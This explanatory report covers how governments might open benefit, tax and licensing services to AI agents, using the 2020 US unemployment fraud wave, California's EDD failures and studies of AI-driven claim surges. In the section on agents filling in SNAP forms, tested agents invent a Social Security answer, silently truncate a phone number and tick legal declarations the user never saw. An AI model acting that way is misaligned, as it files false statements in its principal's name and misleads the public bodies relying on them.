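# Opening government digital services to AI agents without inviting fraud

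## What AI agents do when they use a public service

An AI agent is software built on a language model (the type of program behind ChatGPT) that plans steps and uses other systems to complete a task. An agent asked to order a birth certificate can search for the right office, open the website, read the pages and fill in the fields. AI companies have offered such agents to the public since 2025, and some people now use AI to understand government rules, renew licences or claim benefits. A public body that opens a service to agents may pay people who aren't entitled to the money or turn away people who are.

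The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts, such as a tenant who wants housing benefit or a firm that needs a permit. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. They are usually different parties, which matters when something goes wrong, because a principal may tell the truth to an agent that then files something else. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send structured requests to another without going through a web page.

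The law already gives different responsibilities to different kinds of people who help others with official business. *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*, by Propel, a US company that makes software for benefit recipients, distinguishes three kinds: assisters, who explain and prepare but carry no liability; preparers, who are responsible for what they submit; and representatives, who act fully in the applicant's place. An AI agent cannot bear liability under current US law, so Propel proposes that agents start as assisters.

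### Three routes into a service

A person can sign in to a service with their own login and have an agent click and type for them in the web browser. This is already possible on any site that does not block automated visitors, because the public body does not have to build anything. But unless someone declares the agent, the public body may see only an ordinary user in its logs and have no operator to contact when the same mistake appears in hundreds of forms.

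Registered software that uses an API leaves a much clearer trail. The operator applies for access, receives a key that accompanies every request, and sends data in a format the public body sets. The body can therefore identify the sender and cut it off. Few governments offer this yet. In *RADAR*, a World Bank team, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), sent agents from several AI companies to government websites in 166 countries. Vota (2026), in *Please Build Social Services for AI Agents That Finish the Job*, reports that the score for machine-readable access was zero in 84% of the team's observations.

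Software can also file claims without an agreed interface, as happened in 2015, when Intuit, the maker of the tax program TurboTax, began faxing applications for SNAP (the US food assistance programme formerly called food stamps) to state agencies. Intuit listed itself as the applicants' authorised representative. According to Propel, states received applications containing only special characters, the federal Food and Nutrition Service had to issue emergency guidance, and Intuit shut the system down by 30 January.

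On the remaining route, the government runs the assistant itself and so becomes the operator. These assistants vary in how much they do. Britain's GOV.UK Chat helps people find and understand information, warns them against sharing personal details, and filters out any they type anyway (Government Digital Service, 2026). Ukraine's Diia.AI also lets people obtain residency certificates and pay fines in the chat, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity* (Carrasco, Littig and colleagues, 2026) describes a more autonomous agent, Abu Dhabi's AutoGov, which renews licences, pays utility bills and books routine health appointments without the resident starting each transaction. Assistants can also help officials. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California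 caseworkers' service delivery* (2026) covers a pilot in which an assistant fills in parts of benefit applications for social workers.

Whichever route it takes, an agent sends a query, an application or a claim. A query is a request for information, such as what the rules are or how far a case has got, and changes nothing. An application is a request for a decision or a document, such as a licence, and a claim is a request for money. In practice, they differ in the consequences of a mistake. A wrong answer to a query can mislead someone or expose a stranger's data, and an office can usually withdraw a licence, but money sent to the wrong bank account is hard to recover. The categories overlap somewhat. A SNAP form is called an application but belongs with the claims, and an income certificate, which Diia.AI also issues, may later serve as evidence for a claim at another office.

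### How well agents complete government forms

In mid-2025, AI agents could hardly fill in paper-style forms at all. *FormGym* (2025) tested whether agents could place a person's details in the right boxes on an image of a form. Agents without special tools had near-zero accuracy, mainly because they could not locate the boxes.

A 2026 test on live benefit websites went much better, though not well. Staff working on Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* asked two consumer products, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, to fill in California's and Florida's online SNAP applications, but not submit them, for an invented single applicant who lived alone and had no income. Both agents found the right website and programme, and both got past the bare minimum application. ChatGPT Agent uploaded a bank statement. Claude Cowork failed to upload it but pointed out that its balance differed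 from the one on the form. Neither agent finished within an hour without manual help.

The agents' errors are more instructive than their speed. Propel supplied a phone number with one digit too many, and both agents entered the first ten digits without asking, although Claude Cowork had noticed the problem. The form also required a Social Security number, which Propel had not supplied. ChatGPT Agent wrote that the applicant did not have one, and Claude Cowork wrote that she had applied for one and was waiting. Both ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read the legal statement. The trial was small and informal, and the models behind such products have since improved, so designers should treat the hour-long struggle with drop-down menus as out of date. But better models may still guess when a form asks for something the person has not mentioned, because whether an agent stops to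 ask is partly the operator's choice.

Websites also cause some of the failures. Jordan and colleagues compared how well chatbots explain public services with how well agents can reach the page for one service, which in most countries was ordering a birth certificate. In all 166 countries, the score for explanation was higher than the average score for reaching the page, by a mean of 2.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two scores use different rubrics, so the size of the gap means less than its direction. The gap was no smaller in rich countries. Saudi Arabia and South Africa shared the widest, at 5.12 points, while Togo's was 0.83. Jordan and colleagues attribute the gap to how governments build their portals, including page addresses that change, pages whose content is assembled only in the browser, and controls that block automated visitors. Some of those controls are justified, but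 the score does not distinguish them from bad engineering.

AI agents are further along in giving advice than in taking action, though their advice is still imperfect. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests how well models help people navigate SNAP, the best model scored 76.93% in October 2026. None of these tests followed an agent through to submitting a form. Vota points out that the citizen's work begins at the login page, which is where the agents in *RADAR* stopped.

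### Fraud, honest error and surges of valid claims

Fraud means deliberately deceiving the public body to get something the law does not allow. It takes four main forms, shown here with unemployment benefit. With a stolen identity, the fraudster claims in the name of a real person who knows nothing about it; US agencies received many such claims during the pandemic. With a false statement, a person claims under their own name but leaves out wages or invents a dependant. In an account takeover, an intruder gets into an honest claimant's account and changes the bank details to redirect the payments. With a fictitious employer, fraudsters invent a company that exists only on paper, report wages for supposed workers, and then claim benefit based on those wages.

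No single check catches all of these frauds. A perfect identity check at enrolment stops people from enrolling with a stolen identity, but it doesn't stop a claimant who uses their own name but hides a wage, or an intruder who gets into the account six months later. Comparing claims with wage records catches the hidden wage, but not a fraudster who invents an employer and writes its wage records.

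An honest error can put the same wrong entry on a form as fraud does, and agents make the two harder to tell apart. An investigator looking at Jane Smith's form would see a real person's false statement about her Social Security number above a ticked declaration that she has read the terms. But she never saw the question and did not lie. A ticked box used to be fair evidence that the claimant at least had the declaration in front of them. It is much weaker evidence once software ticks it by default, so Propel wants agents never to tick a legal acknowledgement unless the user also sees the full text.

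Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use "flooding" to mean AI agents straining a service by increasing the number or complexity of requests. For example, an agent might discover entitlements a person had forgotten to claim, or turn a one-page complaint into twelve pages of legal argument. In almost all of the 84 possible cases they collected, people had a chatbot write the text and went through the rest of the procedure by hand. Flooding can include fraud and error, but much of it may come from people asking for what the law already promises them. A jump in volume is therefore a reason to examine the claims, but is not by itself evidence of cheating.

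### Friction as a screen

Valid claims can surge because friction, meaning the time, effort or money that a procedure requires, now keeps many eligible people from claiming. Schmitz and colleagues sort this friction into three types, using a scheme that Moynihan, Herd and Harvey published in 2015. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, what its rules mean and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the effort of following the rules, such as filling in forms, supplying payslips and meeting deadlines. Psychological costs are the strain of the process, such as having to explain the same case to several officials. An agent can reduce all three by summarising the rules, drafting the form, attaching the documents and asking the office for updates.

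A simple model shows what follows. It goes back to work by the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser in 1982, and it assumes that people apply when the chance of success times the benefit exceeds the cost of applying:

p × B > c

A person with a 50% chance of getting a $60 payment can expect $30 on average from applying. If applying takes $40 worth of time and trouble, nobody in that position will apply, but if an agent cuts the cost to $2, many will. The lowest chance at which it is worth applying is the cost divided by the payment, which is two in three at $40 and one in thirty at $2. At the higher cost, only people with strong cases apply. At the lower cost, even a claim with a one in twenty chance, worth $3 on average, is worth making. A fraudster can make the same calculation, after allowing for the risk of getting caught, and apply under many names.

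The $2 figure may even be high. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital describes asking an agent whether his house's council tax band, which sets his local property tax, was fair. It replied that his band was higher than all his neighbours'. He stopped it there, but reckoned it could have gathered official data on nearby houses, written an appeal and submitted it with one click from him, for about 12p. At that price, an appeal worth £100 makes financial sense if its chance of success is better than about one in 800.

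Nobody does this calculation exactly, and stigma or forgetfulness often matters more to an individual's decision. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the model often describes whole populations accurately. They cite Boston, where reports to the city rose by 33% after it introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

Friction is hard to defend as a screen because its burden differs from person to person, so it keeps out strong claims as well as weak ones. Suppose a cleaner has a 90% chance of the same $60 but would have to miss a shift worth $60 to visit the office. Her claim is worth $54, so she doesn't apply. A man with a 20% chance has a claim worth only $12, but he applies because he has filled in such forms before and can do it for $10 of effort. Nichols and Zeckhauser saw a possible benefit in such ordeals, since a long wait costs well-paid people more in lost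 earnings and might leave the queue to those in need. But lost earnings are only part of the burden. Forms are hardest for people who struggle with official language, own no scanner, cannot take a call at work or are ill. When US states resumed eligibility checks after the pandemic for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, 17 million people lost coverage for procedural reasons, according to Propel, without anyone having found them ineligible.

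Easier applications therefore bring in speculative appeals and fraudulent claims as well as the cleaner with a valid claim. If a public body makes applying difficult again, it shuts out all three, probably starting with the cleaner. If it keeps applying easy, it has to check applications to separate the valid ones from the rest, which tedious forms used to do badly.

### How many people use AI to deal with government

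A sizeable minority of people already use AI when dealing with public services, mostly to ask questions. In Germany, one person in nine has used AI in contact with the authorities and another 27% can imagine doing so, according to *KI-Hilfe bei Amtsdeutsch und Behördenschreiben* (2026) by Bitkom, the country's digital industry association. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* cites a British survey in which 16.3% of people with a recent legal dispute, not necessarily with the state, had asked a chatbot for help with it. In a July 2026 American survey by the payments company PayIt, 12.4% of online service users had found services through AI-assisted search, as MeriTalk SLG reports.

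Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, found from usage logs that government and civic matters take up almost twenty times as large a share of Americans' non-work AI conversations as they do of Americans' time. About half of these conversations happen outside office hours. The logs count conversations, not people, and Americans spend only a tiny share of their time on these matters. Armstrong (2026), in *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*, reports that licences, fines, fees and taxes make up 40.1% of the government and civic conversations, and social services 15.4%.

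People ask AI questions much more often than they let it act for them. By March 2026 more than 200,000 Ukrainians had used Diia.AI, and the assistant had delivered a little over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. That is about three certificates for every hundred users. Many more people say they are willing to let an agent act for them. In the 44-country survey by Carrasco and colleagues, 60% of those who rated their AI skills as intermediate or better would do so, against 36% of the less skilled. The survey reached only regular internet users, so it leaves out many of the people whom forms deter most. If actual use follows the same pattern, the cost of applying will fall first for people who are confident with AI, while people like the cleaner will still pay the full $60.

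## Studying how earlier fraud waves got in

In the spring of 2020, US unemployment insurance became much easier to claim, and new claims rose about thirtyfold within a month. Fraudsters took a large share of the money. Applying had become easier before anyone had built a better way for state agencies to tell valid claims from false ones. AI agents had no part in this, but they could bring the same problem back.

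Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's wage for a limited time after a job loss. Each state runs its own programme under broad federal rules. (The federal count of 53 "states" includes the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.) In an ordinary claim, the former employer provides independent evidence, because it has reported the worker's wages and can confirm that the job ended. Much of the fraud in 2020 got through because a claim no longer needed an employer, or because staff had no time to read what employers told them.

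### How claims outran the checks

Michele Evermore, a senior fellow at the National Academy of Social Insurance, gave a congressional committee weekly figures for new unemployment claims in *Testimony of Michele Evermore* (2026). People filed 211,000 claims in the first week of March 2020 and nearly 3.3 million two weeks later. The previous record was 695,000, set in October 1982. People filed 6.6 million claims in the last week of March and another 6.6 million the week after.

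The agencies that had to process these claims were short of money and staff. Federal funding for running the state programmes was at a 50-year low. The federal budget paid for 419 full-time posts to guide and oversee the states in 2006, but only 168 in 2021. Much of the software was very old. One Californian employee still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years, and colleagues with 25 years' experience could handle the system better than he could.

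Also in the last week of March, Congress added three programmes. One paid $600 a week, later $300, on top of other unemployment benefits. Another gave extra weeks of benefits to people who had qualified for regular insurance. The third, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), covered people regular insurance left out, such as the self-employed. States took 35 days on average to start the programmes, and Congress amended them twice while they ran.

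Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) lacked the usual check with an employer. A self-employed hairdresser has no employer to confirm her wages or that she has stopped working, so states took her word for it. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), applicants could claim for lost self-employment income, and even for jobs they had not yet started, without sending any documents. This got money to people who needed it, and at one point about half of all recipients were on PUA. But someone with a stranger's name and Social Security number could make the same declaration, and the two forms would look alike. Congress began to require proof of past work only when it extended the programme in December 2020.

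A false claim could also pay a lot at once. The Labor Department told states to backdate PUA claims to the first week the person was eligible, which could be as early as February 2020. Someone who applied in August could collect six months of benefits immediately. In the simple model of applying, the supplement and the backdated weeks raised the benefit, the missing documents made applying easier, and overworked staff made a false claim more likely to succeed.

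Criminals also used the same stolen identities to file claims in several states. Each state could see only its own claims, so a name that appeared once in each of five states didn't look suspicious to any of them. The fix was a shared service, the Integrity Data Hub, which helps states spot people who claim in more than one state. Government Executive reports that all 53 state workforce agencies were using it by September 2023.

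### What California missed

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) received nearly 2.4 million claims in April 2020, about 13 times as many as a year earlier. The fullest account of what happened next is the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention Have Led to Billions* (2021). EDD paid out $111 billion between March and December 2020, including about $10.4 billion to claimants whose identity it later could not confirm. Some of them may have been honest people who ignored a letter asking them to confirm their identity. But the auditors expected the total to grow because EDD was still waiting for identity documents from another large group it had already paid.

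One warning sign was many claims in different names from the same address. This can mean that someone is collecting other people's mail, though a homeless shelter or a large block of flats can produce the same pattern. EDD did not act on such addresses until September 2020, after it had received 7.4 million claims, more than 1,700 of them from a single address.

Even then, EDD acted on only some of what it found. One analysis produced 26,000 suspect addresses with more than 555,000 claims, but EDD treated that list as informational and stopped payment only on the 250,000 claims from a shorter list of 10,000 addresses. The auditors looked at three addresses that appeared only on the longer list. At one of them, people had filed more than 80 claims, and EDD had failed to confirm the claimant's identity for more than 70. Its fraud tools had missed another 12, on which it paid more than $300,000.

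Stopping payments was also slow. Until late July, two EDD employees went through a daily system report of suspicious claims and stopped the payments by hand. The auditors pulled the reports for six days between April and June, and each listed more than 1,000 claims. EDD received 5.6 million claims before it automated this step.

EDD normally holds payment when it doubts a claimant's identity, then pays the missed weeks if the person turns out to be genuine. Early in the pandemic, its managers lifted this hold to speed up payments, mistakenly believing that other safeguards would catch the bad claims. In most cases, those safeguards blocked payments for future weeks but not for backdated ones. One person applied on 3 August and reported being out of work since 2 February. EDD stopped the claim the same day, then waived the stop and paid almost $22,000 for the 26 weeks already past. It was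 never able to confirm who the claimant was.

In all, EDD paid more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 such claims before it restored the hold in August. It also paid $490 million on 93,000 claims whose owners later proved genuine. So more than half of the claims it let through were genuine, but they accounted for only about a third of the money. Lifting the hold helped people who needed to pay their rent, but EDD made a mistake by also lifting it for backdated weeks, where a single payment could be worth months of benefit.

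EDD was also comparing claims with employers' records. This can reveal hidden wages, as well as impostors who claim in the name of someone who still has a job. Between March and November 2020 the comparison produced more than 840,000 matches, four times the 2019 workload. EDD mailed the employer a form for each match, and staff had to read the reply. By the end of November they had finished 113,000 matches and were still working through replies from August, and EDD kept paying each claim until staff reached it.

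California's Employment Development Department (EDD) did not routinely compare its unemployment claims with prison and jail records. Prisoners are ineligible because they are not available for work, so this check would have caught claims in their names whether they or someone outside had filed them. In 2016, 35 states already compared claims with state prison records and 28 with county jail records. EDD told the California legislature in 2018, 2019 and 2020 that it was considering doing so. It later estimated that it had paid about $810 million to some 45,000 claimants, most of them on Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, whose details matched those of prisoners.

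Before the pandemic, Washington state had used the prison check to deny nearly 1,500 claims over 17 months and had recovered almost $250,000. That might not have seemed worth much effort, but a check that saves little in a quiet year can save hundreds of millions of dollars when claims surge. By then it is late to start negotiating for the data. EDD spent months getting access to California's own prison records.

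Outsiders warned EDD repeatedly. In May 2020, the Labor Department's inspector general told it to expect at least $1.2 billion in potential fraud. Bank of America, which issued the benefit debit cards, sent EDD a list of almost 66,000 suspect accounts in July and another of more than 150,000 in early September. EDD could not show the auditors that it had responded to either list. The public also reported fraud, filing more than 1,800 reports on the busiest day, compared with 6,000 in all of 2019. EDD had assigned a single employee to handle these reports, whose position became vacant in July. From April to October, it responded to fewer than 2% of the reports submitted through its website.

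EDD already had much of the information it needed, including the addresses, the daily reports, the employer matches and the bank's lists. But too often it did not hold payments on suspicious claims. When it did act, it acted in bulk, and a later freeze of 1.1 million claims caught honest people too. A public body that opens a service to agents should therefore test how it handles suspicious claims at many times the normal volume, as well as whether its software can spot them.

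### How much the fraudsters took

The best-known national figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. In *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), GAO estimated that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid in that period.

Nobody could investigate every claim, so GAO worked from a sample of more than 2,500 payments, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fraudulent pandemic claims higher than originally reported*, a reposted newspaper editorial. GAO checked the sampled payments against other federal databases for signs of fraud, used statistical methods to fill in missing results, and extrapolated the results to the whole programme. It also built an economic model of claims. The range is a 95% confidence interval, which allows for the chance that the sampled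 payments were unusual but does not, by itself, allow for mistakes in deciding which payments were fraudulent.

The Labor Department told GAO that its estimate was probably too high. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Brent Parton, a senior department official, argued that GAO had extrapolated too much from a small sample and had measured "fraud risk" rather than fraud. A typing error or an out-of-date record can make a legitimate claim look false, and when each sampled payment represents a vast number of others, a few such mistakes can noticeably change the estimate.

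GAO rejected the criticism, saying that it had used several data sources and validity checks to deal with uncertain cases and had erred on the side of caution. In an interview with the Federal News Network, *This line of federal improper spending is among the most galling*, a GAO official called the figure "likely understated" because GAO had no full picture of the fraudulent cases to sample from. The two sides are worried about different errors: counting honest claims that look false, which raises the estimate, and missing good forgeries, which lowers it. GAO's checks address the first error better than the second, so the department's case for a much lower figure is not strong, but the sample is not enough to settle the matter.

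Earlier estimates were lower, partly because they covered less. A previous GAO report, also called *Unemployment Insurance*, had put fraud at over $60 billion. GAO took the low end of the Labor Department's 2021 fraud rate for regular insurance, applied it more widely, and warned readers to treat the result with caution. In February 2023 the department's inspector general put the figure at more than $76 billion. *Up to 135 billion in pandemic unemployment fraud and still counting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, attributes much of the later increase to GAO's inclusion of an estimate for PUA.

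GAO's analysis found higher fraud rates in PUA than in other unemployment programmes. States have officially listed 19% of all PUA benefits as overpaid, compared with only 4% of benefits in the programme that gave extra weeks to people who had already qualified for regular insurance. These figures include honest mistakes, which PUA's new and confusing rules may have made more common. Still, the large difference is what one would expect if the employer's evidence had been keeping false claims out.

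### How much came back

States have recovered little of the money. The Department of Labor's *Pandemic Overpayments Established and Recovered by State* gives totals for the three emergency programmes, as reported by 26 April 2026. States had formally decided that $62.6 billion was overpaid and had recovered $5.5 billion, or about 9%. They had also waived $13.7 billion, which the rules allow only where there was no fraud.

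The totals combine fraud with honest error, so it is unknown how much of the $5.5 billion came from fraudsters. Even if all of it did, it would equal only 4% to 6% of GAO's estimate, though that estimate also covers regular insurance. By May 2023, the last date for which GAO separates fraud from error, states had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion.

State reports are also unreliable. California lists only $131 million in overpayments across the three programmes, far less than the $810 million EDD itself estimated it had paid in prisoners' names. AEI's *Pandemic unemployment fraud data continue to amaze* points out that this makes California look good at recovery, because California has recovered 18% of its listed PUA overpayments, while Colorado, which lists far more, has recovered about 2%. Vermont reports recovering three times as much PUA money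 as it had overpaid. New Jersey filed no report at all for two programmes that had paid its residents over $20 billion. A high recovery rate may therefore only mean that a state did little to find overpayments.

Prosecutors have recovered some money too. In *Inspector General Anthony D'Esposito Testifies Before House Ways & Means on Billions* (2026), the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General counted 1,800 convictions and $2.2 billion in recoveries, restitution and forfeitures. That total may overlap with what states reported, so adding the two could count some money twice. The office also found nearly $1 billion left on prepaid benefit cards in 21 states, $912 million of it linked to potential fraud. Evermore warned the same committee that some of those balances may belong to honest people who lost a card or were saving the money.

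Nearly all the useful work against fraud has to happen before the money is paid out, because overpayments get harder to recover with time. For two of the three programmes, states could deduct an overpayment from a person's later benefits for only three years. Deductions also don't work against a thief who claimed in someone else's name, because the later benefits belong to the victim.

### Fake businesses and ghost students

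Fraud waves have also hit tax offices and colleges. Under Australia's goods and services tax (GST), a registered business subtracts the GST it has paid on purchases from the GST it has collected from customers. If the result is negative, the Australian Taxation Office refunds the difference. In 2021 and 2022, tens of thousands of people registered fake businesses, reported purchases they had never made and collected refunds. The method spread through social media.

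Many of these people used their own names, so identity checks would not have stopped them. The tax office paid refunds to newly registered businesses without checking that they had traded. AI had no known part in the fraud. The tax office has since pursued those involved through Operation Protego and has held back more suspicious refunds for review.

In the United States, "ghost students" are enrolled at a college only on paper. A fraudster applies in a stolen or invented name, often to a community college with open admission and online courses, and collects the grants and loans meant for living costs. Colleges did not check that applicants were who they claimed to be. Ghost students appeared before ChatGPT, but fraudsters now use software to send applications in bulk, and a language model can write the coursework that keeps a ghost student enrolled until the aid arrives. In June 2025 the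 US Department of Education told colleges to check the photo ID of certain first-time applicants for federal aid, in person or over live video.

The missing checks were already needed before AI. Fraudsters got through the unemployment system mostly before ChatGPT existed, using stolen data and simple declarations, and the Australian fraudsters needed only a tax form. AI lets one person make more attempts and makes each attempt more convincing when someone questions it.

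### What states reported in 2026

In early 2026 the National Academy of Social Insurance and the association of state workforce agencies asked all 53 agencies how they deal with fraud, and 34 replied. Evermore gave Congress the first results in March and described today's fraud as "organized, automated, and increasingly AI-enabled". Nearly every state that replied expected more attempts over the next year, and several named AI as a growing concern.

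*State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (Evermore and Parker, 2026) reports that every state that replied had seen at least two types of fraud in the past year, and most commonly four or five. False claimant identities and fictitious employers came up most often. States also described software that submits claims automatically, bots on the websites where claimants manage their benefits, accounts that fraudsters open well before they use them, and attempts to redirect payments after approval. Criminal groups often target several states at the same time.

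AI is one of many tactics on that list. Neither the testimony nor the later brief gives a number of AI-assisted claims, and an agency would often struggle to count them because a well-written false claim looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. The states' answers are good evidence that officials regularly see automation, but weaker evidence of how much of it depends on language models.

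Fraud patterns also differ widely between states. Some states deal with stolen identities every day, others only once a month or once a year. In some, nearly all the fraud comes from organised groups, and in others it comes from individuals acting alone. A public body should therefore study its own cases before copying another's defences.

Losses have still fallen. Evermore told Congress that fraud had declined, in some states to nearly zero, and Evermore and Parker report that payments to identity thieves are down dramatically. Attempts have not dropped back to their pre-pandemic level, but fewer succeed because many states now flag most suspected fraud before they pay, using identity checks, cross-matches and shared data.

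This good news may be overstated, because the states were reporting on themselves, 19 did not reply, and undetected fraud is not counted. PUA, which had the highest fraud rates, has also closed, so losses would have fallen somewhat even if states had changed nothing. The federal government's assessment is also less favorable than the survey's. In June 2026 the Labor Department told states to act against fraud or risk losing administrative funds, and blamed weak identity verification among other failings, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026). The department named California, Illinois and New York but gave few details, and California's governor rejected the criticism.

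The new defences have also not yet faced a surge like that of March 2020. Evermore and Parker found that manual review is the bottleneck, because better detection gives staff more flagged claims to check. Evermore told Congress that some states have already dropped fraud-prevention projects and cancelled contracts after losing federal pandemic money. If agents brought a sudden rise in claims, most of them valid, the same staff would have to clear many more flags while honest claimants waited.

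The table sets out the main gaps and what public bodies did about them.

| Where | Missing check | Consequence | Later repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states, PUA | Proof of past work or earnings | Higher fraud rates than in other unemployment programmes | Congress required documents under its December 2020 extension |
| US states | Comparison of claims between states | Criminals could use one stolen identity in several states | All 53 agencies now use the Integrity Data Hub |
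| California | Review of addresses with many claims | More than 1,700 claims from one address | EDD began to act in September 2020, at first on only part of its list |
| California | Cross-match with prison records | About $810 million paid in prisoners' names | EDD obtained prison and jail data in late 2020 |
| California | Hold on payment while identity was in doubt | More than $1 billion paid on almost 77,000 suspect claims | EDD restored the hold in August 2020 |
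| California | Automatic stop on suspicious claims | Two employees worked through daily lists of over 1,000 claims | EDD automated the stop in late July 2020 |
| California | Separate request for backdated weeks | Months of benefit paid at once | EDD required a separate request from September 2020 |
| California | Enough staff to read employers' replies | 113,000 of 840,000 matches reviewed by the end of November 2020 | Still on paper, with a backlog, when the auditors reported |
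| Australia, GST | Evidence that a new business had traded | Refunds to businesses that did not exist | The tax office held back more suspicious refunds |
| US colleges | Proof that the applicant was a real person | Grants and loans paid to ghost students | Photo ID checks for certain first-time applicants from 2025 |

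## Deciding which services and actions to open

A public body can block AI agents, tolerate them on the website it built for people, or give them a supported interface. It can choose differently for each action. For example, a tax office might build an interface that lets agents look up deadlines, tolerate agents that fill in returns on its website, and block all agents from changing a bank account.

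### Blocking, tolerating or supporting agents

Blocking means turning away visitors that look automated, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is easy for people but hard for software. According to the Burnes Center's *AI Agents Are Coming for Government*, blocking might stop agents from reserving scarce services, submitting fraudulent requests or overwhelming a system with volume. It makes the most sense where a service is first come, first served. If an office releases twenty driving test slots at midnight, agents can take them all before most people have loaded the page.

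Blocking agents is also getting harder. Schmitz and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably distinguish people from software. An agent working in someone's own browser may look like that person, and a block can't stop someone from pasting a chatbot-written appeal into the form. But it does stop honest people who need an agent's help with a confusing website. In Computer Weekly, Loosemore argues that adding obstacles to keep agents out would start an arms race between the government and its citizens that both would lose.

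Tolerating agents costs nothing to set up and is the default when a public body makes no decision. Agents then read pages written for people and guess at whatever they can't find. Even a good website may not work well for them. Jordan and colleagues found that several governments with high scores on the usual rankings of digital services did less well when agents tried to use their services.

In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a US government team (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues) asked ChatGPT and Gemini questions that each had one correct number as the answer. The questions drew on USAspending, which covers federal spending, and PLACES, a set of local health statistics. The chatbots got none of the spending questions right and 2.1% of the health questions. When the team gave models the data directly, the models read it correctly almost every time, so the difficulty lay in finding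 it. The chatbots also credited wrong figures to PLACES, and a user who followed the link would have found a real government website and might have trusted the number. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones probably do better.

A supported interface is an access point that the public body has built for software and can close. Many recent ones use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The public body runs a server that offers a short list of "tools". Each tool does one job and has a description of the information it needs. Suppose someone asks an AI model what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The model picks the tool that fetches local health statistics and supplies the year, the measure and the type of area. The server turns this into an ordinary API request and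 returns the figure, which the model puts in its answer.

Mendoza's team built servers like this for both sources and tested them with Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy rose from 18% to 95%. The test covered only public data, so it is good evidence for opening information to agents but provides little evidence about opening claims to them.

Support has advantages besides identifying the operator. A public body can test a single-purpose tool much more thoroughly than it can test an agent navigating a website. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall*, Boston's chief information officer, Santiago Garces, says the city would be more comfortable blocking less secure tools once a secure route exists.

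The drawbacks are the cost of building and securing the interface, and the risk of attracting more use than the body can handle. Some data owners also fear that a server would encourage people to misuse their figures. Mendoza and colleagues reply that people already get federal data through chatbots; ChatGPT alone sent 12 million visits to federal websites in August 2025. That answer is good for public statistics but much weaker for benefit claims, because an interface that makes it easy to send a thousand claims may well lead to more of them.

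Many people will go on using government websites themselves, including those who can't afford a good agent or don't want one. GovStack's *The Strategic Shift to Agent-Based Infrastructure* argues that governments "must stop building for human eyes" and treat the API as their main product. But a public body that neglected its website would give people without agents a worse service for the convenience of those who have them.

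There is a strong case for opening public information to agents. For any service that uses staff time or money, the decision depends on how many more requests the service could handle and how much a false request could cost.

### Services that AI may already be straining

The main evidence on surges is the study of flooding that Schmitz and colleagues published in August 2026. It covered 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax, courts and freedom of information, in 12 countries. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be seeing a surge because of AI, and a human reviewer cut the list to 2,210. Models then gathered evidence on these and recommended which to keep. The reviewer made the final decisions and kept 84 cases, fewer than one in twenty.

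Every case had to meet three conditions. First, AI had to be able to make the service easier to use in a specific and plausible way, such as by drafting a complaint that people can submit online. Second, there had to be evidence that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation, and an increase alone was not enough. Third, a government source or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper or a legal journal, had to have attributed the change to AI. This third condition ruled out the most candidates.

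Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. In 87% of cases, the mechanism was legally sophisticated text that had become easy to produce. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Courts and legal services accounted for 19 cases, complaints to regulators for 10, and benefits for nine. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

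Most of the people involved seemed to be acting in good faith. Exceptions included Brazilians who sought disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised campaigns that submitted freedom of information requests or voter roll challenges in bulk.

The study can't show that AI caused these surges, as Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge. Demand for a public service also changes when the rules change, the economy weakens or a newspaper reports what people could claim. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of the figures began rising before ChatGPT came out. Computer Weekly cites a rise of over 60% in British benefit appeals since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022, but other changes over that period could also have contributed to it. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need a comparison, such as similar services whose users differ in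 how much they use AI.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. But their judgments may not be independent, since officials read the same news and ChatGPT is an easy explanation for a growing backlog. The argument is stronger where officials could see signs of AI in the documents. In South Korea, for example, the authorities responded to a surge in online litigation with a service for checking whether case numbers are genuine, which suggests people had been citing cases that don't exist.

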